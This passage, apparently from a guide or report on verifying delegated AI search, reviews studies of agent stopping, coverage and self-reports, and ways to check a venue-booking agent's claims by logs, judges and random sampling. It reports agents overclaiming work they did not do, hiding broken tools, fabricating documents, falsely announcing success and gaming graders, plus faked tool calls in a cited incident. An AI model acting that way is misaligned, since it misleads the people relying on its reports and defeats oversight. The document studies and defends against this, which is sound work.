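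Gupta and colleagues combine precision (P) and recall (R), the two measures used in *WebMall*, into a single score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They also count how often the agent's list matches the correct one exactly. Suppose 20 venues qualify and the agent lists 18 of them and no others. Its F1 is about 0.95, but the list isn't an exact match, and the cheapest venue may be one of the two it missed.

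Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had the highest average F1, 81.9%, but only 66.1% of its answers were fully correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 79.0% and 65.2% on the same measures. These results date from January 2026. Newer models have since overtaken both systems, so the gap may have narrowed.

Some of these errors matter more than others to someone looking for the best option. About 10% of the Gemini agent's answers included every correct item plus at least one wrong one. A firm will catch a wrong venue when it checks for step-free access before booking. Another 10% contained nothing correct. The remaining flawed answers, about 14% of the total, included only some of the correct items, and the firm has no way to notice what is missing.

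If an agent finds 90% of the qualifying venues and price doesn't affect which ones it misses, it has a 10% chance of missing the cheapest. Gupta and colleagues observe that agents tend to miss obscure items. The risk is higher if cheap venues tend to be poorly advertised, which seems plausible for church halls and community centres.

Running the Gemini agent eight times instead of once raised the share of fully correct answers from 67.2% to 85.7%. If the 85.7% includes every question that at least one run got right, a user would still have to work out which run to believe. The firm has an easier job because it can merge the lists from several runs, which keeps every venue that any run found, and then remove the venues that don't qualify.

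### Agents lack a good rule for stopping

Gupta and colleagues consider deciding when to stop perhaps the most critical skill in their test. An agent searching the web gets no signal that its list is complete, so it has to judge whether there are no more items or it just hasn't found them. In one case, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held the answer, couldn't open it and gave up. The Gemini agent had the same problem but tried other sources and got part of the answer.

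Gupta and colleagues score only the final list, so they can't show what made an agent stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) directly studied the decision to stop in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave seven agents trivia questions and a search tool, then made the tool return irrelevant paragraphs, sometimes for a few steps and sometimes throughout. After each result, they asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful.

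The agents could tell when search results were useless, but most of them rarely stopped to answer when they were. They called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer just one. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from what it already knew.

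These agents searched for too long, whereas an agent that misses venues has usually searched too little. In both cases, what the agent has found isn't what makes it stop. When the small models were told they had eight actions, they mostly answered on the eighth. With sixteen, they answered on the sixteenth, made about twice as many calls and did no better. Similarly, if a firm asks for at least 50 checks, the agent may stop at 50 regardless of what it has found.

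Writing a stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly at best. Having the surrounding software enforce the rule worked better. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to give a final answer, which raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 50% to 60%. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without prompting, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, so the problem may shrink as models improve. The trivia questions used in the test also make early stopping look better than it would in a task like comparing this week's room prices, because a model may remember which band a singer belonged to without searching.

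The opposite mistake is to answer before the evidence is sufficient. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, introduce SeekBench, a benchmark that checks for this mistake in the record of each search. Experts labelled more than 1,800 steps from 190 searches, and language models then applied the same scheme to many more. The scheme checks whether each reasoning step rests on evidence the agent saw, whether the agent rewrites a failed query, and whether it answers only when it has enough evidence. Across 28,493 searches, Shao and colleagues found that agents trained by reinforcement learning were good at gathering evidence but weaker at reasoning from it. An accuracy score doesn't show this difference, because an agent that guesses right gets the same mark as one that checked. All of these agents used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so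 the method is more useful to a principal than the rankings.

### A few searches per basket

In *ComboShoppingBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) counted the searches agents make when shopping for several things at once. Their 291 tasks include equipping a new phone and ordering a meal for a group. The catalogue is a frozen copy of a real one and has 4.3 million ordinary products, plus takeaways and local shops.

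GPT-5.5 with thinking on was the most successful agent and averaged 4.9 searches per basket. Across 22 combinations of model and settings, the average ranged from 2.2 to 6.1. One product search can bundle up to eight queries but returns at most 45 products. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.3 product searches per basket, so it saw at most about 105 of the 4.3 million products.

That fraction is less worrying than it sounds because nearly everything in the catalogue is irrelevant to any one basket. More searching also didn't go with more success. MiniMax-M3 with thinking searched the most, 6.1 times per basket, and completed 25.4% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking searched 2.9 times and completed 49.5%, while GPT-5.5 completed 61.2%. Many failures, such as choosing the wrong coupon or accessories that didn't fit together, had little to do with search.

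The tasks also ask only for a valid basket, not the best one. Li and colleagues first assembled one valid basket for each task, with an AI agent's help, to make sure the task was solvable. A third of the agents' successful baskets had no product in common with the one Li and colleagues had assembled. Most tasks therefore have many solutions, and an agent can pass by stopping at the first one it finds. The success rates don't measure how far that basket falls below the best, so they can't be used to check a claim that an agent found the best option.

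### Options that no effort will reach

An agent can't search some venues, however long it works. If it relies on a search index, it can find only what the index contains. Websites can also restrict automated access by requiring a login or a test meant for humans, or by using a file called robots.txt to list pages that programs should not visit. An agent that respects these rules can't open some pages that an employee could open in a few seconds.

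Payment methods can narrow the options further. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which lets people buy inside ChatGPT, and a protocol for agent purchases, as Allouah and colleagues note. Google developed its own payment protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Bansal and colleagues. If an agent may buy only through one such scheme, it can't choose merchants who haven't joined. The firm avoids this limit by telling the agent not to book anything, so the agent can recommend a venue that only takes bank transfers.

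How far an agent searches can also depend on who owns it. *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, summarises a theoretical paper that compares agents provided by a shop to rented bowling shoes. Both are easy to use and suited to the place that provides them, but the shop has an incentive to design its agent in the seller's favour. A booking site, for example, may have little reason to build an assistant that mentions cheaper rooms on other sites.

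Suppose 60 of the 400 venues appear only on a site that blocks agents. Coverage then can't exceed 85%. If the best venue is equally likely to be any of the 400, there is a 15% chance that the agent could never have found it, and running the same agent again won't change that. The firm can at least make the gap visible by asking the agent to record "could not open" separately from "not checked". Someone can then look up those venues by hand, or the firm can claim only to have found the best venue listed in the sources the agent could reach.

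### What to look at first

The quickest check is to see where the options came from. The request named two booking sites and a city directory, so if every venue on the list comes from one booking site, the agent either skipped the other two sources or couldn't open them. Agents are known to stick with a poor source. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave agents a working backup for a broken search tool, one of the small models had switched to it by the fourth step on only 17% of questions.

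The number of queries is less informative, as the shopping baskets showed. It is useful mainly when it is too low for the job. Two queries can't have covered three sites unless one searched two sites at once, and an agent that made no query about catering can't know the total cost unless the venue pages included it.

With three equally promising quotes, the first to arrive will be the best a third of the time, so one booking in which an agent chose the first quote is weak evidence that it didn't compare them, but a repeated pattern is much stronger evidence. If speed has nothing to do with quality, an agent that really compares three quotes each time will choose the first in eight or more of ten bookings only about once in 300 sets of ten. A firm that books regularly should therefore record the order in which quotes arrive.

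Finally, the firm can check whether the agent listed the venues it rejected and its reasons. If it didn't, it may never have compared them. But reasons are little evidence of a fair comparison. Allouah and colleagues told their agents to explain how every product on the page measured up, and the agents still favoured the top row.

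## What the agent's report of its search is worth

On Thursday evening the agent sends the firm its choice of venue and an account of how it chose. Suppose it says that it compared all 400 venues on both booking sites and in the city directory, and that Harbour Hall is the cheapest. Nobody at the firm watched the search, so how much the firm should believe this account depends on how often agents' accounts of their own work are true.

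The firm may also have a *search log*, in which the software that runs the agent records the queries the agent sent, the pages it opened, the tools it called and what each of them returned. An *overclaim* is a report of work that the log shows the agent didn't do.

### How often agents overclaim

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured this for agents that review files. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing the configuration of a cloud system (100 files), deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), vetting a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files), and planning a software team's next few weeks from its backlog (519 files). For each task, the agent is asked to write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped its review.

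Smyth and colleagues tested eight proprietary models in their makers' own coding tools and four open-weight models in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Every task fitted comfortably within the amount of text the proprietary models can take in at once, so lack of room doesn't explain any files those models skipped.

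To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues found the lines in each file that appear in no other file. They counted a file as touched if any of those lines appeared in the output of a tool the agent called. Listing the file's name didn't count, but a single line from a long file did, so the measure overstates how much the agents read. A language model then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of untouched files and sorted the report into one of three groups. The last column of the table gives the share of planted defects that the agents failed to report.

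| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| It left files unread and said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| It left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| It left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

In 67.9% of runs, the agent never saw any line of at least one file, and in 80.4% of those runs its report misled the user. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

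Some misleading reports contained no false statements. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and it had left 85 of the modules unread. Other reports were candid. In one, Claude Opus 5 listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and called the largest unread group "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

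The middle category is open to argument, since someone who wants a one-page security brief may not mind if the agent skips some files, and may not expect a list of them. The explicit claims are harder to excuse, and they show that a claim of completeness was weak evidence here. Even if all 366 complete runs came with such a claim, only 47% of the 775 claims would be true. Before reading the report, a user could have put the chance of a complete review at 32%. A claim of completeness should have raised that to 47% at most.

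Differences between the tasks account for part of the pattern in the defect figures. Agents that claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, but agents that admitted gaps in their review had the highest miss rate. Many of their runs came from the proof task, whose defects were the hardest to spot. Comparing runs by what the agent had read is cleaner. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

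Splitting up the work improves coverage. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times. In half the runs, the models had to hand parts of the review to *subagents* (other agents that do part of the job and report back), and in the other half they were not allowed to. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But when a review was incomplete, the agent misled the user 93.8% of the time, up from 80.7%. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 to 183, so a firm would be better off with subagents, though it would almost never be warned when they missed something.

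### How far files stand in for venues

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other work. They made the tasks laborious because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it or its maker. If models behave better when they recognise a test, ordinary users get worse reports than those in the study.

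A venue search and a file review both involve working through a long list in which one overlooked item can overturn the conclusion. This is the similarity that matters most when checking a claim to have found the best option. The planted defect in the file review corresponds to the better venue in the search. The firm's request names its sources, so the list of venues is nearly as definite as a folder of files.

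But a file always opens, while a booking page may be slow or blocked, and the agent may have to write to the venue and wait for a price. An agent therefore probably checks a smaller share of the options in a market. Overclaiming could be more or less common there, since an auditor has a clearer duty to read everything than someone looking for a room. We can't assume that the firm's agent will mislead it 80.4% of the time, but an agent that says "I compared all 400" may have opened very few.

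### What agents leave out after a search

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, studied agents that search the web. They collected 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three conditions, much as the venue must be free on both days, seat 30 and have step-free access. A language model then went through each search and recorded, for every candidate answer and every condition, whether the search results supported the condition, refuted it or left it open, and whether the agent treated it as met.

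Ko and colleagues call it *illusory completion* when an agent treats a question as settled even though some condition is unsupported or refuted. This happened in four ways. The agent asserted that a condition held without evidence, overlooked evidence against it, kept repeating searches that found nothing new and then answered anyway, or stopped without considering the condition.

The most accurate agent tested, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, but 52.1% of its answers had at least one unverified condition, so some of its correct answers were not fully verified. That does little harm in a quiz with an answer key, but the firm has none, and it would find out that nobody had checked for step-free access only when a guest in a wheelchair arrived.

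Ko and colleagues also tested LiveLedger as a remedy, which shows the agent an updated ledger of evidence after each step. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%, and the share of underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%. Making the same agent search for longer reduced that share almost as much, to 52.9%, but it took about 27 extra steps and raised accuracy only to 41.3%. LiveLedger barely helped Tongyi DeepResearch, whose share of underverified answers went from 52.1% to 51.4%. A running ledger therefore seems worth having, although about half the answers were still underverified.

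Agents also hide source failures. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues gave 11 widely used models 200 tasks that they had sabotaged. When the tool for reading a file was broken, the agents answered anyway without mentioning the problem an average of 62.5% of the time. When the right file was unreadable but a similarly named one sat beside it, they used the wrong one without saying so 53.6% of the time. When users asked for a document that doesn't exist online, the agents wrote and saved a fake one 45% of the time. That figure excludes cases where the agent gave any hint that the file was fake.

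If a booking site fails to load, an agent looking for a venue might fill in last year's price from a review page without saying so. Asking for honesty helps. When Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess and to report anything that went wrong, the rate of concealed problems in the file-reading tasks fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. The firm can easily add such an instruction, but it isn't enough on its own.

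### When "done" means done

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) is closer to the errands people actually delegate. It simulates 47 real cases of patient advocacy, such as getting a new walker for someone covered by two insurance schemes. The agent has to deal with clinics, insurers and suppliers to find out who pays, get permissions and place orders. Agents met every requirement in 46.7% of 1,974 runs across 14 models.

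Reviewers who didn't know the results read each agent's closing summary. They found 717 summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of those claims (32%) were untrue. The count excludes the 34% of all summaries that mixed finished and unfinished work. The boundary between the two groups is blurry, since the first two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and others had to settle their differences.

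Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer service, where a database shows whether a refund or flight change happened. Advani calls it a *false success* when the agent announces a change that the database doesn't contain. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and 616 of those failures were false successes. If agents also claimed success in every successful run, about 7% of their success claims were false.

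So the share of false claims was about 7% in customer service, 32% in patient advocacy and at least 53% in file review. The tests define completion differently, but false claims were more common where agents more often failed to finish the work, which happened in 18%, 53% and 68% of runs respectively. BABA-Bench shows the same pattern between models. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, and 88% of its completion claims were true. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 13.5% of its runs, and 30% of its completion claims were true. A firm deciding how far to trust an agent's claim that it is done should therefore check how often that agent completes that kind of job. A claim to have made a routine booking may deserve some trust, but a claim to have searched 400 venues exhaustively deserves much less.

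In Advani's data, false successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect and change the state of the phone or account. Perhaps agents are less likely to claim success falsely when the other party can check. Advani presents this as an observation, not as proof of a cause, because only one setting gave the customer this access, it produced just 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from airline tasks in other ways. Still, the firm loses nothing by asking Harbour Hall directly to confirm its quote.

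### Why agents do this

The usual explanation is that training rewards appearing to finish the work. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the grader reads only the final report, a report that convincingly presents unfinished work as complete can score as well as a report of finished work, and better than one that admits the gaps. Claiming to have done the work saves little effort on a short task but far more on a review of 519 documents.

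Smyth and colleagues add a variant in which the grader makes no mistake. If training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, nothing in training distinguishes a model that learned to do the work from one that learned only to say it did. The second model would behave perfectly until it met a task long enough that it reported work it hadn't done.

Several findings support this explanation. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in July 2026 that later versions of o3 from a single training run more often favored what they believed their grader would reward over what users or developers wanted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that models cheat most on its hardest tasks, where doing the task is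 hardest compared with claiming to have done it.

None of this shows that reward pressure caused the overclaims in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues didn't test for that, and other causes would produce similar reports. For example, Guo and colleagues suggest that a tool failure often reaches the model as a brief line of text with no instruction about what to do next, so the model treats it as a minor glitch and carries on.

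Some errors look more like careless reading than salesmanship. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and then approved the proof. It also wrote that every step came with a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model seems to have described the proof it expected to find. An agent could similarly describe a venue's usual lunch package instead of the one actually offered.

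The company that deploys a model can also instruct it to make false statements. It can do this through the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. Anthropic found that, in some cases, its Mythos 5.1 model complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that instruct it to assert things it knows are false. A booking site could presumably tell its assistant to claim it had compared the whole market.

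### Training agents to admit gaps

If rewards are the problem, developers can try rewarding honesty. OpenAI trained later models on tasks they could not complete and rewarded them for admitting failure. The results so far suggest that the models become honest mainly in situations similar to those in training. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 never hid that a requested document didn't exist, but it hid the broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases and a failed download in 72.5%. The GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that training began, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. We can't tell whether that figure would have been higher without the training, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 that skipped it to compare against.

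In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a different approach called *confessions*. After giving its normal answer, the model writes a separate account of where it fell short of its instructions. During training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model loses no reward by admitting that it cut corners. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and found that when it lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training improved the honesty of the confessions only modestly.

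Confessions suit delegated search because the firm could read one before deciding whether to trust the report. But a model can confess only the faults it can recognise. An agent that skipped a booking site can find the omission in its own log, but one that wrongly believes it read about step-free access won't confess that it didn't. OverclaimBench did not test confessions, so its results don't show whether they would have exposed the unread files. A firm can ask any agent to list what it didn't do, but it would have to check that list too.

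### Checking the report against the log

The check is simple enough for an office manager to do. The manager first splits the report into separate claims, paying most attention to numbers and to verbs such as "compared", "confirmed" and "checked". The manager then looks for the log entry that supports each claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or without support. For the firm's report, the result might look like this.

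| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched both booking sites and the directory | Listings from the first site and the directory; a login page, three times, from the second site | Contradicted |
| It compared all 400 venues | Listings that name 340 venues; 40 opened venue pages | Contradicted |
| Harbour Hall costs $2,600 | A written quote for $2,600 with tax, lunch and equipment | Supported |
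| It has step-free access | Nothing about access | No support |

Only what a tool returned can support the agent's report of its search. A request for a page shows only that the agent tried to open it, and the agent's notes can't support the report because they are also its own account of the search. OverclaimBench applies the same rule to files, so compiling 221 modules didn't count as reading them.

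A claim marked "no support" may still be true. Harbour Hall may well have a ramp, and one phone call will settle it. The contradicted claims matter more here because they change what the recommendation means. The agent has found the cheapest of 40 venues, and the firm can decide whether that is good enough or have the agent look at more.

Counting is tedious, but software can do it. OverclaimBench measured coverage by searching the tools' output for lines unique to each file, which required no judgment. A firm with a list of venue names can search the returned pages for each name, and if a name never appears, the agent didn't see that venue. The firm should also search for the prices, because finding a name shows only that the agent saw the venue listed.

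In a few minutes, the firm can also check the log for options that the report omits. If a returned page shows a qualifying venue at $2,300 and the agent never mentions it, the firm has found what looks like a better option, which may refute the agent's claim. Ko and colleagues' agents sometimes ignored refutations in their search results. A long run of near-identical queries at the end of the log is another bad sign, since it suggests that the agent got stuck and stopped without resolving anything.

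Even a log that supports every claim shows only what the agent read, not how it interpreted it. In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report about one defect in six even when they had read every relevant line, and an agent could misjudge a venue just as easily. The log must also come from the software around the agent, not from the agent itself. Smyth and colleagues recount that METR examined about 1,300 transcripts from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96. Most venue searches carry no such risk, and proving to an outsider that a log is genuine is a separate problem.

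### Asking a model to do the checking

A log can run to hundreds of pages, so firms will want another model to read it. How well that works depends on what the firm shows the model and asks it to do.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the rules. He made each of 300 faulty runs by inserting one fault into a correct run, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check, and mixed them with 100 clean runs. Two judges used the same small open model. One saw only the customer's request and the final reply, while the other saw every step and was told to check each one.

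Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge was given the same text for the faulty run as for the original, fault-free one. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, and flagged the fault-free versions exactly as often, so none of its flags were real detections. The step-checking judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

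Then Mohammadi tested the fault that matters most for overclaiming, in which the agent does everything correctly but adds an invented statement to its reply. The step-checking judge caught one invention, an apology that promised a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. In one case the reply said that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although the record contained no subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them in order and passed the run without checking whether the reply matched them.

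These results come from one simulated desk and one small model, and a stronger judge would probably do better. An even smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which makes its flags useless despite its high detection rate. So before relying on any judge, the firm should test it on a few reports known to be accurate and count how many it flags.

Advani tested larger models as judges of customer-service transcripts and also got poor results. He scored each judge by the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges tended to rate transcripts that ended confidently as successes, and false successes also end that way.

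A simple statistical classifier based on word patterns scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged a tenth of all runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of its flags were false alarms. It needs labelled examples, and its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline cases and tested it on retail cases, or the reverse. It is therefore useful to a company that handles thousands of similar requests, but not to a firm that only needs to book one meeting.

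OverclaimBench suggests a better way to divide the work between software and a model. Software identified which files the agent had touched, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, only had to compare the report with that list. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgment eight times, all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases. The judgments could agree and still be wrong, but the judge had a much easier question to answer. The firm could similarly have software count the venues, then give a model one claim at a time and ask it to quote the log entry that supports the claim or say that there is none. Mohammadi didn't test a separate check of this kind, but a person can look up each quoted entry in seconds.

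### A report worth asking for

All of this is easier if the agent writes a report that someone can check. The firm's request already asks for a list of venues with totals and saved pages. The agent should add a summary that gives the sources, the queries, the venues found and rejected, the sources it couldn't reach and the reason it stopped. An honest account of the same search would look like this.

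| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources searched | First booking site; city directory |
| Sources not reached | Second booking site: login page on all three attempts |
| Queries | Seven, each with its filters, time and number of results |
| Qualifying venues found | 340 |
| Priced and rejected | 39, each with its total and the reason |
| Not checked | 300 |
| Choice | Harbour Hall, $2,600, written quote attached; step-free access not confirmed |
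| Why the search stopped | 5 p.m. deadline on Thursday |
| Claim | Cheapest of the 40 venues priced |

Carelessly made-up entries are easier to catch because the entries have to be consistent with one another. The chosen venue, the 39 rejected ones and the 300 unchecked ones have to add up to 340. If the agent gives the deadline as its reason for stopping but sent its last query on Monday morning, the reason is wrong. The last row also replaces "the best venue" with a claim that the search can support.

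The rows for failures are there because a form with a single box for the winner may push an agent to put something in it. Guo and colleagues found that agents concealed problems more often when the user required a fixed answer format, such as a choice among listed options. Without the required format, the rate of concealed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, from 95% to 72.5% for another and from 87.5% to 52.5% for a third. A box for "not reached" lets the agent report a failure, although nobody has tested whether this layout helps.

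The firm shouldn't expect the form alone to make the agent's report accurate. BABA-Bench required agents to link each claim in their closing summary to evidence, and nearly a third of the clear completion claims were still untrue. Someone has to follow a few of the links, starting with the entries that would change the decision if they were wrong.

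## Re-checking a sample of the options

The agent priced only 40 of the 400 venues, according to the search log. To find out whether any of the other 360 would have cost less than Harbour Hall, someone has to price some of them. If the firm chooses which ones at random, it can also calculate how much it has learned about the venues it didn't price.

### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose the firm has a spreadsheet draw 59 of the other venues at random, prices them by the formula in its request, and finds that none beats Harbour Hall. If 5% of venues were better, each draw would have a 95% chance of landing on one that wasn't. The chance of 59 such draws in a row is

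0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

The firm can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the venues beat the agent's choice. The 95% means that if 5% or more were better, the firm would get a clean sample like this less than one time in 20.

To rule out a share q with 95% confidence, the number of draws n must satisfy (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes roughly 3/q draws when q is small. Ruling out 1%, for example, takes 299 draws. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three and use it to estimate how common a complication could be when none of their patients has had it yet.

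These figures assume an endless list. When the list is short, each venue the firm prices leaves fewer unchecked venues that could be better, so the firm needs fewer draws. Statisticians call this adjustment the finite-population correction. It hardly matters when the sample is a small share of the list, but it matters a lot when the share is large.

| Better venues to rule out | Draws from an endless list | Draws from the other 399 venues | Time at ten minutes each |
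|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (10%) | 29 | 28 | 5 hours |
| 20 (5%) | 59 | 55 | 9 hours |
| 4 (1%) | 299 | 210 | 35 hours |
| 1 (0.25%) | 1,197 | 380 | 63 hours |

The last row, where exactly one venue is better, is the relevant one for a claim that the choice is the best. In that case, 59 checks will find the better venue only about 15% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the firm must price 95% of the list, which is almost as much work as pricing all of it. If the sample contains no better venue, few venues on the list are likely to be better, but one may still exist, and it may be $20 or $1,000 cheaper. The method is suitable for checking a claim that the choice is in the top 5%, but it is nearly useless for checking a claim that no venue is better.

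Nine hours is also a lot of work for one meeting room. The firm might put in that much work for a year of bookings, or pay for software to do it at ten cents per check.

The firm should draw the sample itself, after the agent has reported, so that the agent can't prepare for it. If a venue in the sample doesn't answer the phone, the firm should keep trying or record it as unresolved. Replacing it with a venue that answers would bias the sample if cheap halls with no office staff are the slowest to reply. A person doing the checks can also include the 60 venues behind the booking site's login page.

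### Looking where a better venue is likely to be

A firm that mainly wants to catch a mistake should concentrate its checks where a better venue is most likely to be. Suppose it thinks a better venue, if there is one, has a 70% chance of being among the 100 with the lowest advertised hire fee. If there is a single better venue, the firm has a 41% chance of finding it by drawing all 59 checks from those 100, compared with 15% if it spreads them evenly across all the venues.

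Because the firm chose where to look, it can no longer draw conclusions about the share of better venues on the whole list. It is also relying on a guess about where the agent went wrong. Splitting the checks is a reasonable compromise. With 29 random checks and 30 aimed ones, the firm can still rule out a 10% share of better venues, and it has a decent chance of catching an obvious miss.

### Checking what the agent threw away

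On another booking, the agent might read all 400 listings, reject 300 as unsuitable and price the remaining 100. The firm would then want to know whether any of the 300 were actually suitable.

Lawyers face this problem when they have to hand over the relevant documents in a lawsuit. Software ranks perhaps a million documents, people read those near the top, and the rest go unread. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the proportion of the unread documents that are relevant. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the unread documents and counts the relevant ones.

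For the venues, the firm might draw 60 of the 300 rejects and check each one, preferably without looking at the agent's reason for rejecting it. If none is acceptable, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on the share of rejects that are acceptable, so up to about 15 of the 300 may be. The finite-population correction lowers that limit to 13.

Elusion of about 4% can still mean that the agent missed most of the acceptable venues. If only five of the 100 venues it kept are acceptable, and it wrongly rejected 13, its recall is 5 out of 18, or 28%. Elusion is low whenever acceptable venues are rare, so the firm should always compare the number of acceptable venues the agent may have missed with the number it found.

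In legal document review, a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion (the share of unread documents that are relevant) with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which led to what *Heuristic Stopping Rules* calls an "odd fixation" on that number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that citing a 2% margin at 95% confidence is a roundabout way of describing a random sample of 2,400 documents. These figures don't show how well the review went. Even if all 2,400 turn out to be irrelevant, a million unread documents could still include about 1,250 relevant ones.

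### When reviewers stop screening

Medical researchers who write systematic reviews, which aim to find every study on a question, have to decide when to stop reading abstracts. The crudest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. This sets the amount of reading in advance, but doesn't adjust for how many relevant studies there are or how hard they are to find. Another rule, which grew out of the legal fixation, is to stop after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one found, so it would never end a search through a list of 400 venues early.

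Many newer stopping rules aim for a recall target, meaning a set share of all the acceptable options. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) describes several kinds, including rules that stop once a hypothesis test can show that the target has been met. On a short list, such a test requires re-checking a large share of the rejects. Suppose the agent has found nine acceptable venues and rejected 300, and the firm wants 95% confidence that the nine are at least 90% of all the acceptable ones. The firm has to rule out two or more acceptable venues among the rejects, which takes checking 233 of them at random and finding none acceptable.

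A recall target also treats every missed item as equally important. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) points out that a large, well-run trial can settle a medical question while a small one adds little. It proposes stopping when there is enough evidence for the decision the review is meant to inform. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules* also weighs the cost of more screening against its expected benefit to the decision, much as Weitzman's rule does for boxes. Basing the stopping point on the decision suits the firm better than a recall target, because the firm loses nothing if the agent overlooks ten acceptable venues that all cost more than Harbour Hall.

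AI models now do some of this screening, and their performance varies widely. According to *PARIS* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing literature reviews, Delgado-Chaves and colleagues tested 18 language models on three reviews. The models cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%, and the results depended strongly on the wording of the eligibility criteria. *PARIS* also cites a test in which GPT-4 matched human accuracy on some tasks, but no longer did once the researchers adjusted for chance agreement and for the imbalance between relevant and irrelevant records. The imbalance matters for venues too, because if three of 300 venues are acceptable, a screener that rejects all 300 is right 99% of the time.

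*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) includes a small check of rejected records. Of 1,131 records, 209 were rejected by all four screening workflows. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. On a second reading, 11 of the 13 were clearly irrelevant, but the other two should have gone forward for a full reading. Nobody established whether those two belonged in the review, and nobody reread the other 196.

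Two doubtful rejections out of 209 is a good record. But if those two were the only ones, a random sample of 13 would have missed both 88% of the time, so the second model helped target the check. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows* can't give an elusion rate, though, because the model chose which records people would reread, so they weren't a random sample.

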